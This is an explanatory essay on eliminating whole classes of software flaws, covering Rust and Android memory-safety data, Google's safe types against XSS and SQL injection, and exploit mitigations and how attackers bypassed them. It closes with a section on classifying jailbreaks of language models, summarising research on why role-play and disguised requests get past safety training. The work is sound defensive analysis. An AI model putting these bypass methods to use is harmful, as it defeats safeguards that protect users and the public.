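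A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, can even delete a check that a programmer wrote. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a C function that adds two non-negative numbers to find a position in a list, then checks that the sum is neither negative nor too large. If the sum is too big for the computer's number format, it may wrap round to a negative number, which the check should catch. But the C standard leaves the result of such a sum undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. One widely used compiler therefore deletes the check for a negative sum as redundant, and the finished program reads memory outside the list.

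Rust, a language for the same low-level work as C and C++, prevents overflows by checking positions while the program runs. A list in Rust carries its length with it, which a C array does not, and ordinary access to an item goes through a test:

```
if position < length:
    return the item at that position
else:
    stop the program
```

An attacker who can trigger the stop may still take a service down, but can't access the neighbouring cells. Kern also describes less drastic responses: a web server can drop the one bad request and keep serving the others, or the list can return a "nothing there" result for the program to handle. The checks often take too little time to matter, and the compiler can omit them where it can prove that the position is in range.

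Rust catches use-after-free errors before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and Rust releases the memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow a reference to the data, and the compiler checks that no reference outlasts it. This program does not compile:

```
let message = String::from("hello");
let r = &message;      // r borrows the message
drop(message);         // releases its memory
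println!("{}", r);     // r would still refer to it
```

A similar program in C would compile and might seem to work in testing. When several parts of a Rust program need to share data, the programmer can use a pointer that counts its own copies and frees the memory only when the last copy is gone. Java and Go solve the problem with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees data that nothing refers to. Rust avoids that extra work by checking programs before they run, so its compiler also rejects some that would have been harmless.

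### What unsafe code leaves open

An operating system has to work with hardware and older code written in C, and the Rust compiler cannot check either. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits a few extra operations such as following a raw memory address. Most of the compiler's checks still apply inside the block, but the programmer is responsible for the extra operations. Rust's own list type contains such a block directly after the check on the position.

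Unsafe code needs careful review, and because it is marked, reviewers know where to look. Android's code for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, contains two unsafe blocks, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). While giving these blocks extra attention, the team found a possible timing error and guarded against it. But Kern points out that code anywhere in the surrounding module can break an assumption that an unsafe block depends on, so experts have to review the whole module.

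*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Android's first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust came from one of these blocks. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. The Hacker News reports that the flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google found it before any public release. Android's hardened memory allocator, a mitigation that surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, would also have turned the overflow into a crash.

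Rust's rule passes the test for class elimination in code outside unsafe blocks. Memory safety has an exact definition, no input can switch off the compiler or the checks it inserts, and the rule covers programs nobody has written yet. Inside unsafe blocks, safety depends on programmers, as it does throughout a C program, but they have far less code to get right.

### Android's record

Google counts the high- and critical-severity memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins, the public notices that accompany its patches. The count includes flaws reported by outsiders and by Google's own staff.

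| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 27 by September, projected to reach 36 | 24% |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% |

The Hacker News gives the 2024 total as fewer than 50. Despite the overall decline, Google says the number rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports. Google compares Android's falling share with an industry norm of about 70%.

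The company is reporting on its own product, but outsiders can check its figures against the public bulletins. Memory errors fell by more than half while the total number of vulnerabilities in the bulletins stayed at roughly 20 a month up to 2022, so the drop is unlikely to be the result of less searching for bugs.

It is harder to say how much of the fall Rust caused. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language, but much of that code was in Java or Kotlin, which Android already used. Rust made up only about 21% of new code in languages suited to low-level work. Google was also testing its older code more heavily and adding runtime protections. Google acknowledges that correlation need not mean causation, but argues that other projects adopted the same tools without seeing a similar shift. This comparison is informal because Google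 does not name those projects or give their figures.

A more direct comparison is the number of flaws per million lines of code. Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and the figure for Rust at 0.2. The Rust figure comes from dividing the single near-miss by roughly five million lines, and one event is very little to base a rate on. If flaws turn up independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing each possible count. The upper end of the 95% interval is the average at which a count of one or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

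```
e^(-m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57 flaws
5.57 flaws / 5 million lines ≈ 1.1 flaws per million lines
```

The data are therefore compatible with a rate of 1.1, more than five times the published one. Even at that rate, Rust code would contain about 900 times fewer memory errors than the C and C++ code.

The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Android contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust at the end of 2022 and about five million in late 2025, so roughly 70% of the lines were less than three years old. If the average line was two years old and flaws last four years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found for open-source projects, people would have found about 39% of the flaws. The upper bound would then rise to about 2.8 per million lines, and the gap would still be about 350-fold.

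The C and C++ figure may be somewhat high for a fair comparison. In 2022 Google reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC. These components handle untrusted data, so researchers have good reason to search them closely. But no plausible correction would close a gap of several hundred times.

If 4% of Android's five million lines of Rust is unsafe, that is about 200,000 lines. At the historical density for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory errors, but people have found one. Vander Stoep says nobody knows for certain why unsafe Rust has so few. He thinks it probably helps that most of the compiler's checks still apply, that unsafe blocks get extra scrutiny, and that programmers wrap unsafe code so that they can judge its safety without reasoning about the whole program.

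### Why it was enough to change new code

By 2024, memory errors in Android had fallen by more than 80%, even though most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 300 memory errors, and each year people find and fix a third of those that remain. At that rate an error lasts about two and a half years on average, the figure Google uses for its own code. Programmers also introduce 100 new errors a year, so the total stays at 300. Then they start writing new code in a memory-safe language, and the number of new errors falls by 20 each year until it reaches zero.

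| Year | New errors introduced | Errors found and fixed | Hidden at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 280 |
| 2 | 60 | 93 | 247 |
| 3 | 40 | 82 | 204 |
| 4 | 20 | 68 | 156 |
| 5 | 0 | 52 | 104 |
| 6 | 0 | 35 | 69 |
| 7 | 0 | 23 | 46 |

Nobody rewrote any old code, and the amount of unsafe code grew until the end of year 4. The number of hidden errors still fell, because people kept fixing old ones while programmers added fewer new ones. Without the change of language, the same repair work would have left 300 errors in place every year. Google's simulation, in which the code doubles in size every six years and the transition takes ten, has the same overall pattern.

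Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, depending on the measurement of vulnerability lifetimes, so rewriting old code first would have been a poor use of effort. Google has instead concentrated on making Rust work smoothly alongside existing C++, and gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars to improve this interoperability.

Android's memory errors fell faster than the change of language alone would explain. If Android's programmers had stopped introducing them completely in 2019, and the existing errors had an average lifetime of two and a half years, the annual count would have fallen from 223 to about 67 in 2022 and 30 in 2024. The actual counts were only 85 and about 36, even though programmers were still writing a good deal of new C++. Google noticed that the decline was steeper than in its simulation, and suggested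 that its work on the safety of the old code may have helped. Heavier testing and runtime protections therefore probably deserve some of the credit that Rust gets in headlines.

### Cross-site scripting at Google

Google's earlier effort concerned cross-site scripting (XSS), a class of flaw in websites. Web pages are written in HTML, which can include scripts, small programs that the reader's browser runs. If a site inserts a visitor's comment into a page without making it safe, any script in the comment will run in the browser of everyone who reads it. The script can then read or change anything on the site that the logged-in reader can. As in SQL injection, the flaw causes a computer to run data as code.

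The traditional defence was to teach developers how to neutralise untrusted text, but the rules are complicated, and a developer often can't tell whether someone has already cleaned a piece of text. A large web application may have hundreds of points where text it inserts could run as a script. If developers handled each of 1,000 such points correctly 99.9% of the time, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Wang, Bangert and Kern conclude in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that decades of inspection and testing had not reliably removed XSS from complex applications.

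Christoph Kern has led a team at Google working on prevention since 2012. The team changed the functions through which programs send text to databases and browsers. Those functions used to accept any string of characters, and a string carries no record of where it came from. For databases, the team introduced a new type of value called TrustedSqlString, which programs can build only from text in their own source code or other trusted sources. The database function accepts nothing else. In simplified form:

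```
query("SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = " + visitor_input)       // does not compile
query(trusted("SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = ?"), visitor_input)   // compiles
```

The second line is an ordinary parameterised query, and the new type makes it the only kind developers can write. If a developer forgets the rule, the program fails to build, and the error message can point to the safe alternative.

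For web pages, Google uses a similar type, SafeHtml, and templates that automatically neutralise text according to where it appears on the page. Google also proposed a web standard, Trusted Types, that lets browsers enforce the same distinction.

Around 2014, Google typically found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024 the total across all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits. Dworken and Weichselbaum (2025), in *Secure by Design*, report an average of less than one a year over the previous three years, across hundreds of applications. Google had increased its payments for XSS reports over time, so outsiders had more reason to look for these flaws, yet they found fewer. Kern adds that Google Photos has never had a reported XSS flaw, and that nobody has reported SQL injection for more than a decade in the hundreds of applications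 that use the safe database functions.

These numbers count reported flaws, and all of them come from Google. According to Dworken and Weichselbaum, an attacker using one of the classic kinds of XSS would have to get past the safe types, the template system and a separate browser policy that restricts which scripts may run. The record therefore shows what all these measures achieved together.

According to Kern's 2024 account, some of the remaining risk comes from certain older components that Google had exempted and not yet converted. He also admits that a determined programmer could rebuild untrusted text, character by character, out of trusted pieces. The result would count as a TrustedSqlString and make SQL injection possible again. Google accepts this risk because its developers have no reason to write such code.

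### Is SQL injection now rare?

Outside Google, SQL injection persisted long after MySQL introduced the fix in 2004. Security experts were already calling it an "unforgivable" flaw by 2007, according to an alert from CISA and the FBI, but David C dates the peak of the attacks to around 2010. He thinks another decade of break-ins led to better defaults, which have made the flaw rare on websites.

David C gives no count to support this, and MITRE's latest Top 25, published in December 2025, ranks SQL injection second, behind XSS. But that ranking mostly reflects flaws in installed products, so it is weak evidence about individually built websites.

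MITRE also reports how many flaws of each class appear in KEV, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It counts 4 for SQL injection, 12 for out-of-bounds writes (the class that includes buffer overflows), 14 for use-after-free and 20 for operating-system command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command that the operating system runs. SQL injection is therefore more prominent in vulnerability reports than among flaws known to have been exploited.

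CISA and the FBI do not directly contradict David C either, because they describe the flaw as persistent in "commercial software products". But their example shows why a low rate per website can be misleading. The 2023 campaign relied on flaws in a single file-transfer product, MOVEit, which thousands of organisations used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*, the criminals may have made as much as $100 million.

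David C is probably right about sites built with modern tools, and Google's record supports him for a company that enforces the fix. But nobody in this debate has measured how many websites still have the flaw, and it clearly survives in installed products. Most database software still accepts queries pasted together from strings, so unless a company's tools block such queries, the fix depends on every programmer using it every time.

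### Conditions, time and cost

Google's successes depended on enforcing rules automatically. Its compilers and code checks reject forbidden operations by default, and a developer who needs an exception has to ask a group of experts. Kern warns that this works only if developers rarely need exceptions, because otherwise the experts would become a bottleneck and developers would resent the delay. Google therefore had to supply safe ways to do nearly everything its developers wanted to do.

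Each rule also needed a condition that a machine could check. No compiler can determine in general whether a query is safe, so Google's rule requires the query's text to come from a trusted source. This forbids some harmless queries, so developers gave up some freedom in return for a rule that a tool could apply to every program.

The programmers who had to follow the rule were also on the defenders' side. Attackers could send any input, but they could not write Google's code. Kern says that safe coding protects against honest mistakes and offers no assurance where programmers may be malicious. Jailbreaks are a harder problem for an AI developer, because a model has to accept instructions from users who may be trying to misuse it.

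The changes took years even inside one wealthy company. Kern's team had been working on prevention for about a decade when XSS reports fell below one a year. Memory errors took about six years to fall below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, and Android still contains a great deal of C and C++. Across the industry, SQL injection remains common in products more than 20 years after MySQL gained prepared statements.

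Kern describes the ongoing work as modest. A small team of security engineers maintains the safe libraries and supports many thousands of web developers. Building the libraries and converting existing applications took substantial work first, and he gives no total for the effort involved.

Vander Stoep reports that switching to Rust has also saved time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google's engineers also withdrew medium and large Rust changes after release about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He compared changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. The comparison may still favour Rust if teams choose it for new, self-contained components and use C++ for complicated repairs to old ones. Google also had staff with time to learn Rust, and a small company may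 not.

### What remained for attackers

Memory errors tend to be more dangerous than other flaws, so eliminating them reduces risk by more than it reduces the number of flaws. In 2022 they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. They also accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have used over the previous few years. A memory error can give an attacker access to everything the affected program can reach, and often a way into other programs, whereas a flaw in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, and only to an app already running on the phone.

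Flaws unrelated to memory did not decline in the same way. Dividing Google's counts of memory errors by their share of all vulnerabilities gives rough totals of 290 vulnerabilities in 2019, 240 in 2022 and 150 in 2024, which implies that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 150 and then fell to about 115. Google describes many of these as logic errors, in which the program correctly follows a rule that its author got wrong. Researchers may have turned to these flaws as memory errors became scarcer, but the bulletins do not record what people were looking for. The bulletins also do not show that attackers moved on, and the 78% figure suggests that they had not by 2022.

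On the web, Google found that it also had to protect the parts of the system that its rules relied on. Dworken and Weichselbaum describe defences against malicious code hidden in a library that a site loads, and against tampering with the shared properties that JavaScript objects inherit. Either attack could lead to XSS even if developers handled all text correctly.

Two kinds of authorisation failure rose in MITRE's 2025 list. In these failures, a program does not properly check whether a user is allowed to do something. Missing authorisation moved from ninth place to fourth. The other kind, which lets a user reach someone else's records by changing a customer number, moved from 30th to 24th, and parameterised queries do not prevent it. These rises may reflect what researchers report more than what criminals do, since the government's catalogue of exploited flaws contains no entries for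 either class.

Authorisation flaws are hard to eliminate because the correct rule differs from one application to the next. A compiler can check that a position lies inside a list, whatever the list is for, but it cannot determine which employees should see a salary or which doctors should see a patient's file. Developers can provide a standard place for these checks and make programs fail to build without one, but somebody still has to write the correct rule. The limits AI developers want to place on their models often raise the same difficulty, because whether an answer is acceptable can depend on who is asking and what they intend to do with it.

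## What do sandboxes and exploit mitigations add while the bugs remain?

People will keep finding memory errors in Android's older code for years. Many other programs are worse off, because their developers still write new code in C and C++. Defenders also use exploit mitigations to make the remaining errors less useful to attackers. They may run a program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can reach, so that an attacker who takes it over can do less harm.

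### How attackers got past four mitigations

*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, breaks a typical attack into steps. First, the program follows a bad address, such as one past the end of a list. The attacker uses this error to change a code address, a stored number that determines which instruction the program runs next, and has to know what number to put there. The program then loads the number and jumps to instructions of the attacker's choice. A memory-safe language prevents the first step, while most mitigations block only a later one.

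Stack canaries came first. When a program calls a function, it saves the address to return to on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's own data. An overflow in that data can overwrite the return address. A canary is a random value that the program places between the two and checks before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, and the program stops. Attackers responded by using errors that let them write directly to a chosen location, and by overwriting code addresses stored elsewhere. The protection is only probable, because an attacker who can read the canary can write the same value back.

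Non-executable memory deals with attackers who put their own instructions into a program's data and make the program jump there. Processors can mark each page, a fixed-size block of memory, as writable or executable but not both. Where this rule applies, the planted instructions never run. Browsers need an exception because their script engines generate new code as they run. Attackers switched to reusing code already in the program, often by stringing together short fragments.

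Address randomisation makes those fragments harder to find by loading the parts of a program at different places each time. Its protection is probable, and a single leaked address can undo it. Suppose an attacker tricks the program into revealing where one function of a shared library sits. Everyone can look up the library's internal layout, so the rest is subtraction and addition:

```
leaked address of the function:                    7,340,500
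its distance from the start of the library:              500
start of the library:                              7,340,000
address of a useful fragment 12,300 cells in:      7,352,300
```

Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated non-executable memory and address randomisation together. The targets included Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer. In five of the six, the attacker could run a script inside the target program, which read a leaked address and calculated the others from it as it ran. Canaries made no difference, because none of the six exploits touched a return address.

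Before a program jumps to an address it has read from memory, control-flow integrity checks that the address is on a list of permitted destinations. The check always runs, but the list usually permits too many destinations. Working out exactly which functions each jump may reach requires analysing the whole program, which is difficult when programs load libraries separately. Practical versions therefore put every function that any such jump might reach on one list, and attackers can call permitted functions in an order the programmer never intended. Microsoft added a version called Control Flow Guard to Windows, and Zhang (2015) reported a general way around it in *Bypass Control Flow Guard Comprehensively*.

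None of the four mitigations would have protected the login program whose ninth memory cell recorded whether the user was an administrator. A nine-character name overwrites that cell without reaching a return address, planting any code or diverting a jump. The attacker doesn't need to know an address either, because the cell comes right after the ones that hold the name. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack.

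### Certain and probable protection

Probabilistic protection depends on a secret, such as a canary or the location of a library. An attacker can guess or steal the secret, so an attack always has some chance of success. Deterministic protection depends on a rule that the processor or the program enforces every time, stopping the program before anything breaks the rule.

A mitigation can enforce its rule every time and still fail to stop attackers. Non-executable memory prevents planted code from running, but attackers found they could take control of a program by reusing its existing code. Address randomisation gives only probabilistic protection, yet Szekeres and colleagues considered it the most comprehensive defence against control-flow hijacking then in wide use, because it hinders attacks that use either planted or existing code.

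Researchers had already built tools that add complete memory safety to existing C programs, but the industry settled for partial rules because the tools made the programs run at less than half speed.

| Protection | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |
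| Address randomisation for the main program as well, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, original version | 16% | 45% | No |
| Complete memory safety added to C | 116% | 300% | No |

The figures are rough because the tools' own developers measured them, using different machines and test programs. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that protections that slow programs by more than about 10% are rarely adopted. For this reason, most Linux systems at the time randomised only the addresses of libraries and left the main program at a fixed address, where attackers could find it.

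### Memory tagging

Memory tagging acts earlier than the other mitigations, when a program uses a bad address. The processor attaches a small secret number, the tag, to each block of memory, and the program's pointer to that block carries the same tag. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ.

Memory tagging is certain to stop some errors and likely to stop others. If the system gives neighbouring blocks different tags, an overflow from one block into the next always fails. When a program frees a block and the system reuses it, an old pointer to that block usually has the wrong tag, but the tags may match by chance. Arm's tags have 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about once in 16 attempts, and a wrong guess crashes the program. An attack that needs three independent lucky guesses works about once in 4,096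 attempts, but it works every time if the attacker can find out the tags.

Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its tagging scheme in 2019 as a way to find bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains why the company thought the original version was too weak to stop attackers. In one mode, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. The scheme also did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global settings. Tags could leak through speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts doing it early. Wrong guesses leave small timing differences that an attacker can measure. Researchers used such leaks to get around tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel on Google's Pixel phones.

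Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version of memory tagging and introduced its own system, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in 2025. The system checks tags immediately and constantly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and in more than 70 other processes. It also frequently changes the source of its random tags and keeps speculative execution from revealing them. To save processing time, Apple tags only smaller blocks of memory. Its memory allocators already prevent many attacks between types of data by keeping each type on separate pages.

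Apple's own attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. It took exploit chains (sequences of exploits) that spyware companies had used against iPhones and tried to rebuild them for the new phones. None could be made to work, even with different bugs swapped in. The team also tried more recent vulnerabilities that it expected to have the best chance of surviving. This is a better test than replaying old attacks, because the team knew how the defence worked and could adapt. But Apple sells the phones, and it also chose the attacks and ran the tests. It published a chart of six chains, but no estimate of how much more an attack now costs.

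Apple names one kind of error that tagging misses, an overflow that stays within a single block. The login program would have this flaw if it kept the name and the administrator cell in one record. Both would then have the same tag, so the ninth character would still land in the administrator cell. Apple says such flaws are extremely rare and that few would support a complete attack.

### CrabbyAVIF and the guard page

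A simpler mitigation stopped the overflow in CrabbyAVIF, Android's Rust image decoder. Vander Stoep says that Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, guaranteed that the flaw could not be exploited. The protection did not depend on a secret that an attacker could guess or steal. The overflow was linear, writing to one memory cell after another past the end of its block, so it had to hit one of the inaccessible guard pages around the block before it reached anything valuable, and the program crashed.

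This bug was in an unsafe block, so Rust did not prevent it, but the guard page caught it. The two protections work differently, so a mistake that gets past one may not get past the other. Guard pages also miss some errors. An error that lets an attacker choose a distant address can skip over the page, and small blocks of memory usually sit side by side with no page between them.

The crash also helped Google find the bug, since an overflow can otherwise damage memory without anyone noticing. The crash report did not clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response until Google fixed the reporting. Some Android manufacturers don't use Scudo. Google has been trying to make it mandatory, and until that happens, Google will keep issuing CVEs for flaws that Scudo would stop.

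### What a sandbox does in a browser

A browser runs code from every site its user visits, so its makers have to plan for successful attacks. Chrome uses separate renderer processes to turn sites' code into pages on the screen, and different sites normally get different renderers. A browser process with more privileges manages files, the network and the renderers. The operating system confines each renderer to a sandbox, so a renderer must message the browser process to request anything outside it.

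Suppose a page on evil.com exploits a memory error in its renderer. Without a sandbox, the attacker could read the user's files. In Chrome, the attacker controls only the renderer for evil.com, which can't access the user's mail on another site. *MiraclePtr status update*, a slide deck by three Google engineers (bartekn, arthursonzogni and keishi), describes two ways to escape the sandbox. The attacker can attack the operating system or the browser process, and either requires another flaw.

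The rule is exact and covers renderer bugs that nobody has found yet, so the sandbox passes questions 1 and 3 of the test for class elimination. Question 2 is harder because the operating system and the browser process, which enforce the rule, have to handle requests from a renderer that the attacker may control. A memory error in the code that handles those requests can let the attacker escape. The sandbox also does not protect data already inside it. Someone who takes over the renderer for a mail site, perhaps through a malicious message, can read the mail there without a second flaw.

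Vander Stoep points out that when a system has many memory errors, attackers can chain them to get past its other defences. Moving new code to Rust therefore also makes sandboxes more effective, because the second flaw an attacker needs to escape becomes harder to find.

Google has also strengthened the processes outside the sandbox. Google's *Use-after-freedom* (2022) describes how the company replaced more than 15,000 ordinary pointers (stored memory addresses) in Chrome with a safer type called MiraclePtr. The new type counts the protected pointers that still refer to a block of memory. If the program frees the block too early, Chrome does not reuse the memory until the count reaches zero, so an attacker cannot fill it with something else. The use-after-free bug remains, but it no longer gives the attacker control over what the program reads.

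Google expected MiraclePtr to protect against about half of the use-after-free bugs in the browser process and to slow the browser somewhat. An attacker may need only one bug from the unprotected half. By June 2023, according to Google's *MiraclePtr* (2024), the protection covered Windows, Android, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS, but not the renderers. Google now rates a bug protected by MiraclePtr one severity level lower than it otherwise would.

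Chrome's V8 sandbox is designed to keep memory errors in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, from corrupting the rest of the renderer's memory. An attacker who starts with a V8 bug would then have to escape both this sandbox and the one around the renderer.

### Did attackers exploit fewer bugs?

Microsoft has the longest published record of what attackers did as mitigations accumulated. Its *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counts the flaws in Microsoft products that attackers used to run their own code on other people's machines, and groups them by when the first known exploit appeared.

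| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 | −24% |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 | −86% |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 | −91% |
| Total | 70 | 20 | −71% |

Subtracting the other two groups from the total leaves 17 zero-days in 2010. Microsoft thinks the fall is probably due to mitigations such as address randomisation and non-executable memory. It also credits customers who installed updates sooner.

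The breakdown suggests that faster updating caused much of the decline. Mitigations can obstruct an exploit before a patch exists, but faster updating helps only afterwards. Exploits that appeared after the patch fell from 53 to 7, while zero-days fell only from 17 to 13. Mitigations could still have produced this pattern if they mainly stopped criminals with small budgets, who tended to copy flaws from published patches, and did little against the well-funded buyers of zero-days. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they include only detected attacks.

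The decline continued after 2013. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports a 2019 talk by Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, who said that the number of exploited flaws had fallen every year since 2010 even though Microsoft was fixing more flaws each year. Large outbreaks had become rare. Miller (2020) attributes this to the rising cost of exploits and adds that many attackers had turned to phishing and other ways of tricking people. Some of the harm therefore probably moved elsewhere as Microsoft's software became safer.

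In iTnews' *Security bleak for ageing Windows, IE*, a Microsoft team explained that an attacker who cares about money will develop an exploit only if it should earn more than it costs. Mitigations take away general-purpose techniques that worked on many flaws, so attackers have to develop new ones that may not work on the next flaw. This argument applies less to spyware companies. Apple says that their exploit chains cost millions of dollars and target very few people, so their customers will pay a great deal for each success.

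### Closed techniques and higher costs

Non-executable memory stops attackers from running instructions they have written into protected memory, however much effort they put in. The main exception is code that script engines generate. Guard pages likewise stop linear overflows out of large blocks. Canaries, address randomisation, Control Flow Guard and sandboxes make attacks harder but do not rule them out. MiraclePtr does some of both, because Google expects it to neutralise the bugs it covers, but attackers can look for bugs it does not cover.

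Exploit counts are a poor way to separate the effect of mitigations from the effect of removing bugs. In 2014 Microsoft saw no exploits that relied on corrupting the stack, according to a news report that Vulners reposted. Stack canaries could account for that, but so could a drop in the number of bugs, since Miller's slides show that Microsoft patched 31 stack-corruption flaws in 2006 and only 3 in 2014. Miller credited both the removal of bugs and the mitigations. Over the same period the number of use-after-free flaws rose from 10 to 184, and canaries do nothing against those.

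If an attacker gets past a mitigation because of a programming mistake, the vendor can patch the mistake and restore the protection. But a mitigation that can be bypassed while working as designed only makes attacks harder. The same distinction applies to a classifier that guards an AI model. Microsoft's bug bounty, which has paid researchers for ways around its mitigations since 2013, separates implementation mistakes from design problems. The programme had awarded more than a million dollars by 2018 (Microsoft, 2018).

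Control Flow Guard was a popular target, and Microsoft kept adding to the list of bypasses that no longer earned a reward. It excluded attacks on return addresses, calls to permitted functions in the wrong context, and attacks through modules without the protection. Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* records four more exclusions between October 2017 and March 2018. In June 2018 the company stopped paying for Control Flow Guard bypasses, saying that it would learn little from more of them until it had changed the design. It kept the feature in Windows as a useful extra layer.

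How a vendor treats new bugs also indicates how much it trusts a mitigation. Google rates bugs protected by MiraclePtr one severity level lower, which gives them less priority but does not treat them as harmless. Scudo stopped the CrabbyAVIF overflow with certainty, but Google still issues CVEs for such bugs because Scudo's coverage is incomplete, so a technique that is impossible on one phone can still work on another.

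Vendors can also pay skilled people to attack a mitigation and time how long they take. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) reports that Microsoft's internal attackers measure how long a break-in takes and that the company designs mitigations to lengthen it. A longer time shows that the attack has become harder. If nobody gets in, the mitigation may have blocked the technique, or the team may have needed more time. Vendors can tell which only if the mitigation enforces an exact rule that the attacker cannot influence.

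## What would count as a class of jailbreak?

Writing an exact rule against a class of jailbreaks requires deciding which jailbreaks belong to it. Software vulnerabilities are classed by root cause, so one change can remove every member of a class, including those nobody has found. Researchers and companies have not agreed on an equivalent for jailbreaks, and group them by the attacker's technique, the underlying cause, the harm unlocked, or the part of the system that failed.

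### Grouping by technique

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than thirty published methods into seven types. Some types describe what the attack does, such as steering the model gradually over a long conversation, while others describe how the attacker produced it, such as by having a second language model write the prompt. The same prompt could therefore belong to one type if a person wrote it and to another if a model did, although the defence receives identical text. When a method fits several types, the survey files it under the dominant one.

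Technique is a natural basis for patching because it is what a developer sees in a report. But blocking a technique may not fix the reason it worked. For example, in *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless question posed as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in their main test, at least one other method succeeded.

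### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and called the first competing objectives. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that they conflict, and the model then sometimes refuses too weakly or not at all.

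The conflict was part of the training method itself. OpenAI based GPT-4's safety training on the method it had used for an earlier model, InstructGPT. That method maximised a score of roughly this form:

```
score = reward for answers that people prefer
        − a × distance from the earlier model's behaviour
        − b × error in predicting ordinary text
```

The constants *a* and *b* set how much the second and third terms matter. Refusing a harmful request can raise the first term, but training also rewards the model for staying close to what it did before. Training a larger model on the same score involves the same trade-off. Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution might require building in safety from the first stage of training.

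They called the second cause mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. A larger model can be more vulnerable for this reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests disguised in one way, and gave unclear responses to 91% of them. GPT-4 could read the same requests and answered 34% of them. If this cause defines a class, the class grows whenever a model acquires an ability that its safety training does not cover.

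The evidence came from about thirty methods, including a few controls, tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The 32 main requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. When the researchers sent them undisguised, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. The best single method worked on 94% of them with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. On another 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at beforehand, at least one of the three strongest methods worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

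These results show that the models were easy to jailbreak, but not why. To investigate the cause, Wei and colleagues took two of their methods and removed only the ingredient meant to make the model's aims conflict. On GPT-4, one method's successes fell from seven to two out of 32 requests, and the other's fell from eight to none. The ingredient clearly mattered, but the researchers could not inspect the companies' models or training data, and they described their confirmation as indirect.

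The two causes remain the usual starting point. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says researchers still poorly understand why safeguards fail. It tries to refine the account by examining which areas of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for the second cause.

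The two causes also overlap, and Wei and colleagues' strongest methods drew on both. Removing one cause may stop such a jailbreak or only weaken it, so a developer who had dealt with only one could not predict which jailbreaks would disappear.

### Do different jailbreaks have the same cause inside the model?

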